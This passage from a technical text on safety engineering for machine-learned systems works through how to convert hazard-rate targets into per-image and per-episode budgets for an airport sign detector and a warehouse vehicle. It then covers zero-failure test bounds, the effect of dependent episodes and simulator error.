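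The third step converts from per sign to per image. The system processes 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. The number of images depends on the time available. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, a pilot who reacts in 3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to work from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, so it must process about ten images a second.

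The system overlooks a sign if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. If the network misses each image independently with probability $p$, then

$$\Pr(\text{sign overlooked}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The sum reaches the limit of $2\times10^{-4}$ at $p\approx0.124$. Pai sets the requirement at $p=0.1$, where the sum is $5\times10^{-5}$, a quarter of the limit. In reverse, multiplying this sum by two signs per flight gives $10^{-4}$ per flight, and dividing by four hours per flight gives $2.5\times10^{-5}$ per flight hour.

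The choice of formula matters. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson approximation and allowed a miss probability of up to 0.19, with confirmation after 5 detections. The exact sum for those settings is $4\times10^{-4}$, twice the limit. Pai acknowledges that his own figures are also somewhat generous, because he considers only situations with a sign present. In his fault tree, the same $2\times10^{-4}$ must also cover false alarms.

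### What the calculation assumes about neighbouring images

The sum treats the 12 images as independent. Pai admits that they are not and relies on tests of the finished network with realistic image sequences. Such tests can check the limit per sign directly, but they don't make the limit per image sufficient. The earlier detector that misses every image of one sign in ten meets Pai's requirement with a miss rate of 0.1 per image, yet it overlooks 500 times as many signs as the limit per sign allows.

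Much weaker dependence is enough to exceed the limit. If one sign in a hundred is dirty, and the network misses dirty signs in 60% of images and clean signs in 9.5%, the average miss rate is still 0.1 per image. But the system then overlooks two-thirds of the dirty signs, or 0.67% of all signs, which is about 33 times the limit.

Assuming independence makes the sign detector's risk look too low, because the detector fails only when several misses coincide, and dependence makes that more likely. The same assumption made the risk look too high for the robot planners described earlier, because a single bad waypoint was enough for a collision and the bad waypoints came in groups.

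Dalla Corte (2026) works in the opposite direction in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, converting a network's error rate into failures per flight hour. If the network produces $N$ outputs an hour and a failure requires $k$ bad outputs in a row, the estimate is $(N/k)\,p^k$ failures per hour, where $p$ is the share of test outputs whose error exceeds a threshold. With ten outputs a second, $p=0.01$ and $k=3$, this gives 0.012. But if bad outputs come in runs of ten, the 360 bad outputs in an hour form 36 runs, each of which is a failure, so the true rate is 3,000 times the estimate. Dalla Corte warns that the formulas rest on strong assumptions, including independence, and offers them only as a possible basis for later work.

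Another of these formulas covers failures that need several bad outputs within a time window. It multiplies the probability for one window by all $N$ outputs in an hour. For the sign detector, at ten images a second, this would give $5\times10^{-5}\times36{,}000 = 1.8$ failures per flight hour, which is 72,000 times the figure above. The formula assumes that the detector could fail at every moment of the flight, but the aircraft meets a sign only once in two hours.

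In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) partly avoid both problems by defining failures as sequences from the start. Their method for automated cars begins with a hazardous scenario, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and then identifies the patterns of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. One pattern might be failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. The method sets separate limits for the scenario and the error pattern, then splits the error limit by the conditions that affect perception. This split would expose the dirty signs in the example above. The last step still leads to limits on single frames, so an engineer also has to know how errors within one condition depend on each other.

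Their top-level limit is the probability that a randomly chosen frame is a crash. A crash occupies only the last frame of a drive, so multiplying this probability by the frames per hour gives crashes per hour. A similar conversion is possible for the warehouse vehicle because its cost is latched.

### The warehouse vehicle

Suppose the engineers train the illustrative vehicle only on encounters. The vehicle has 12 encounters per hour of operation, and each lasts 10 seconds, or 200 steps at 20 Hz.

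| Quantity (illustrative vehicle) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target per hour | from the requirement | $10^{-6}$ |
| Limit per encounter | $10^{-6}/12$ | $8.3\times10^{-8}$ |
| Budget with a latched cost, no discounting | the same number | $8.3\times10^{-8}$ |
| Limit per control step | $8.3\times10^{-8}/200$ | $4.2\times10^{-10}$ |
| Budget with a latched cost, $\gamma=0.99$ | $4.2\times10^{-10}\times\dfrac{1-0.99^{200}}{1-0.99}$ | $3.6\times10^{-8}$ |

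The third row gives the budget for an algorithm that can sum costs without discounting. The code should treat the end of an encounter as terminal, with no later costs, because the budget covers only that encounter. If the simulator continues after a violation, the policy needs the memory flag described earlier.

The last row assumes the risk is the same at each of the 200 steps. In a real encounter, it may be highest when the vehicle first meets the person, or later as it tries to pass. If every violation began in the last 2 seconds, the average weight would be 0.17 instead of 0.43, and the budget of $3.6\times10^{-8}$ would permit 2.6 times the target rate. If they all began in the first 2 seconds, the same budget would permit half the target rate.

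### The size and direction of common mistakes

An engineer can check a budget by calculating how many violations per hour would occur if a policy used all of it. The table lists this rate for six mistakes, each made alone.

| Mistake (illustrative vehicle) | Number used | Correct number | Violations per hour permitted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong episode length: budget for an eight-hour shift applied to one encounter | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $8.3\times10^{-8}$ | $9.6\times10^{-5}$ | 96 times too loose |
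| Count for probability: latched budget applied to a count of violating steps | $8.3\times10^{-8}$ | $3.3\times10^{-6}$ | $2.5\times10^{-8}$ | 40 times too strict |
| The reverse: budget for violating steps applied to a latched cost | $3.3\times10^{-6}$ | $8.3\times10^{-8}$ | $4\times10^{-5}$ | 40 times too loose |
| Limit per step left unchanged when control goes from 20 to 100 Hz | $4.2\times10^{-10}$ | $8.3\times10^{-11}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 5 times too loose |
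| Discounting ignored: undiscounted budget applied to discounted cost | $8.3\times10^{-8}$ | $3.6\times10^{-8}$ | $2.3\times10^{-6}$ | 2.3 times too loose |
| Exposure ignored: hourly target multiplied by 10 seconds | $2.8\times10^{-9}$ | $8.3\times10^{-8}$ | $3.3\times10^{-8}$ | 30 times too strict |

Two mistakes in opposite directions can nearly cancel, so a budget of about the right size is weak evidence that the steps behind it were right. Suppose an engineer ignores exposure, multiplies by 40 to allow for the dwell time, and applies the result to a latched cost. The budget is $1.1\times10^{-7}$, which is only a third too loose and looks plausible. In a warehouse with three times as many encounters per hour, the correct budget would fall to $2.8\times10^{-8}$, but the engineer's would stay the same and be four times too loose.

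### From violations back to an hourly rate

After training ends, an engineer can estimate the policy's hazard rate by dividing its violations by its hours of operation. Six violations in two million hours give $3\times10^{-6}$ per hour. If the simulator runs only encounters, the engineer divides the violations by the number of encounters and multiplies by 12 encounters per hour. The engineer should count violations from the raw record, because using a discounted cost or a count of violating steps would reintroduce the errors in the table.

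A good policy may have no violations at all in the test. The estimate is then zero, which is certainly too low, so the engineer needs an upper bound instead. With a constant rate, the probability of $H$ hours without a violation is $e^{-\lambda H}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda H}=0.05 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{H} = \frac{2.996}{H} \approx \frac{3}{H}.$$

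At any higher rate, a clean run of this length would be even less likely. To conclude that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, we would also need an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

Medical statisticians use the same result, the rule of three, when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. With $n$ patients, the 95% upper bound on the probability is $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* argues for allowing different confidence levels in small early trials.

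For the illustrative vehicle, $3/H$ falls to the target of $10^{-6}$ at $H = 3\times10^6$ hours. One vehicle would need 342 years of continuous driving to accumulate those hours, while a thousand simulators, each running at a hundred times real speed, would need 30 hours. The required total is the same whether the engineer divides it into 30 million six-minute episodes or 375,000 eight-hour shifts.

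Testing only the encounters takes much less time. Three million hours contain 36 million encounters, which last $10^5$ hours in total at 10 seconds each. However, the engineer needs to know the encounter rate, because the test limits the risk per encounter, and converting that to an hourly risk means multiplying by encounters per hour. If the real warehouse has 24 per hour instead of 12, a clean test shows only that the hourly rate is below $2\times10^{-6}$. An engineer who estimated the encounter rate by counting 100 encounters in a little over eight hours should allow for about 14 per hour, the 95% upper limit if encounters arrive independently, and test 18% more encounters. Combining two separate 95% limits guarantees only 90% confidence.

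Pai's limits show the same difference between single decisions and whole encounters. He calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate the miss rate per image to within 0.012, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger error. But independent images must come from different signs, so the engineers can't use them to tell whether misses cluster on the same sign. To show directly that the system overlooks fewer than one sign in 5,000, they would have to test about 15,000 different signs, each with its full sequence of 12 images, with no failures.

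### The chance of passing

A policy whose true rate is exactly $10^{-6}$ per hour has only a 5% chance of completing three million hours without a violation. A policy ten times safer than required passes 74% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the rate has to be about $1.7\times10^{-8}$ per hour, or a sixtieth of the target. Even if the conversion is perfect, a policy trained to a budget that just equals the target will therefore fail this test about 95% of the time.

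The bound is $4.74/H$ with one violation and $6.30/H$ with two, so a test planned from the start to last 4.74 million hours can still pass with one violation. Deciding to extend the test only after seeing a violation is less rigorous. Suppose the engineer passes the policy if it completes three million hours without a violation, but if there is exactly one, extends the test to 4.74 million hours and passes the policy if there are no more. A policy at the target rate then passes with probability 7.6% instead of 5%.

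Testing many policies causes a larger error. Because training runs differ, an engineer may test several versions and deploy whichever passes. If 20 versions all have a rate of exactly $10^{-6}$, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A fresh test of the chosen version brings the chance of passing back to 5%. Any further training also resets the count of hours to zero.

Simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur helps in training, but it makes a test with no violations weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example, a person steps out from between two racks in one of every 1,000 real encounters, but in half of the simulated ones. If no violations occur, the worst case consistent with that result is that all the risk lies in ordinary encounters. These make up only half the test, so it needs 72 million encounters instead of 36 million. Simulating more dangerous encounters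 saves time only if the engineer has other evidence that the ordinary ones are safe, or expects violations and wants to find them quickly.

### Simulator error

The bound applies to the rate in the simulator. To relate it to the warehouse, let

$$\lambda_{\text{real}} = k\,\lambda_{\text{sim}} + \lambda_{\text{new}},$$

where $k$ corrects for violations that the simulator makes too rare or fails to record, and $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ is the rate of violations from causes that the simulator doesn't contain. After $H$ clean hours, the bound on the real rate is $3k/H+\lambda_{\text{new}}$.

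If $k$ is known, more testing can make up for the missed violations. In the earlier example of very short violations, checks at 20 Hz caught only 40% of them, so $k=2.5$ and the vehicle needs 7.5 million clean hours instead of 3 million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same concern about drug trials that report no side effects, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

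Running more hours of simulation does not reduce $\lambda_{\text{new}}$. Suppose shrink-wrap on real pallets sometimes reflects the laser scanner's beam, causing $5\times10^{-6}$ violations per hour, and the simulator doesn't include shrink-wrap. The real rate is then at least five times the target, even after a billion simulated hours without a violation.

### Dependent episodes

The formula $e^{-\lambda H}$ also assumes that violations are independent from hour to hour. If episodes resemble each other, a clean run is more likely at the same average rate, so $3/H$ is too low.

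Exact repetition is the extreme case. Suppose the simulator replays a library of 1,000 recorded encounters, and the policy and the simulator are both deterministic. Running 36 million encounters then repeats each recorded one 36,000 times. If the 1,000 are a random sample of real encounters, the bound is $3/1{,}000$ per encounter, or 0.036 violations per hour, which is 36,000 times the target. The same thing happens by accident if an engineer starts a thousand parallel simulators with the same random seed, since each produces an identical stream of encounters.

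Episodes can also be dependent because they share a site. In the mixed fleet described earlier, half the warehouses have a hazard rate of zero and the other half have twice the average. If the average rate is $10^{-6}$, an engineer who runs all three million hours in one randomly chosen warehouse has a 50% chance of a clean result, rather than 5%. Choosing a new warehouse at random for each episode brings the chance back to 5%.

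Between these extremes, the number of independent groups matters more than the number of hours. Suppose the simulator generates 36,000 warehouses and runs 1,000 encounters in each. If no violations occur, the 95% bound on the share of warehouses that would produce one is $3/36{,}000$, or $8.3\times10^{-5}$. In the worst case, every encounter in such a warehouse ends in a violation, so the bound on the average rate is also $8.3\times10^{-5}$ per encounter, or $10^{-3}$ per hour, a thousand times the target. The bound would be much closer to $10^{-6}$ per hour if encounters within a warehouse were nearly independent, but a test with no violations can't show how violations cluster. It is safer to spread the same number of encounters over as many different warehouses as possible.
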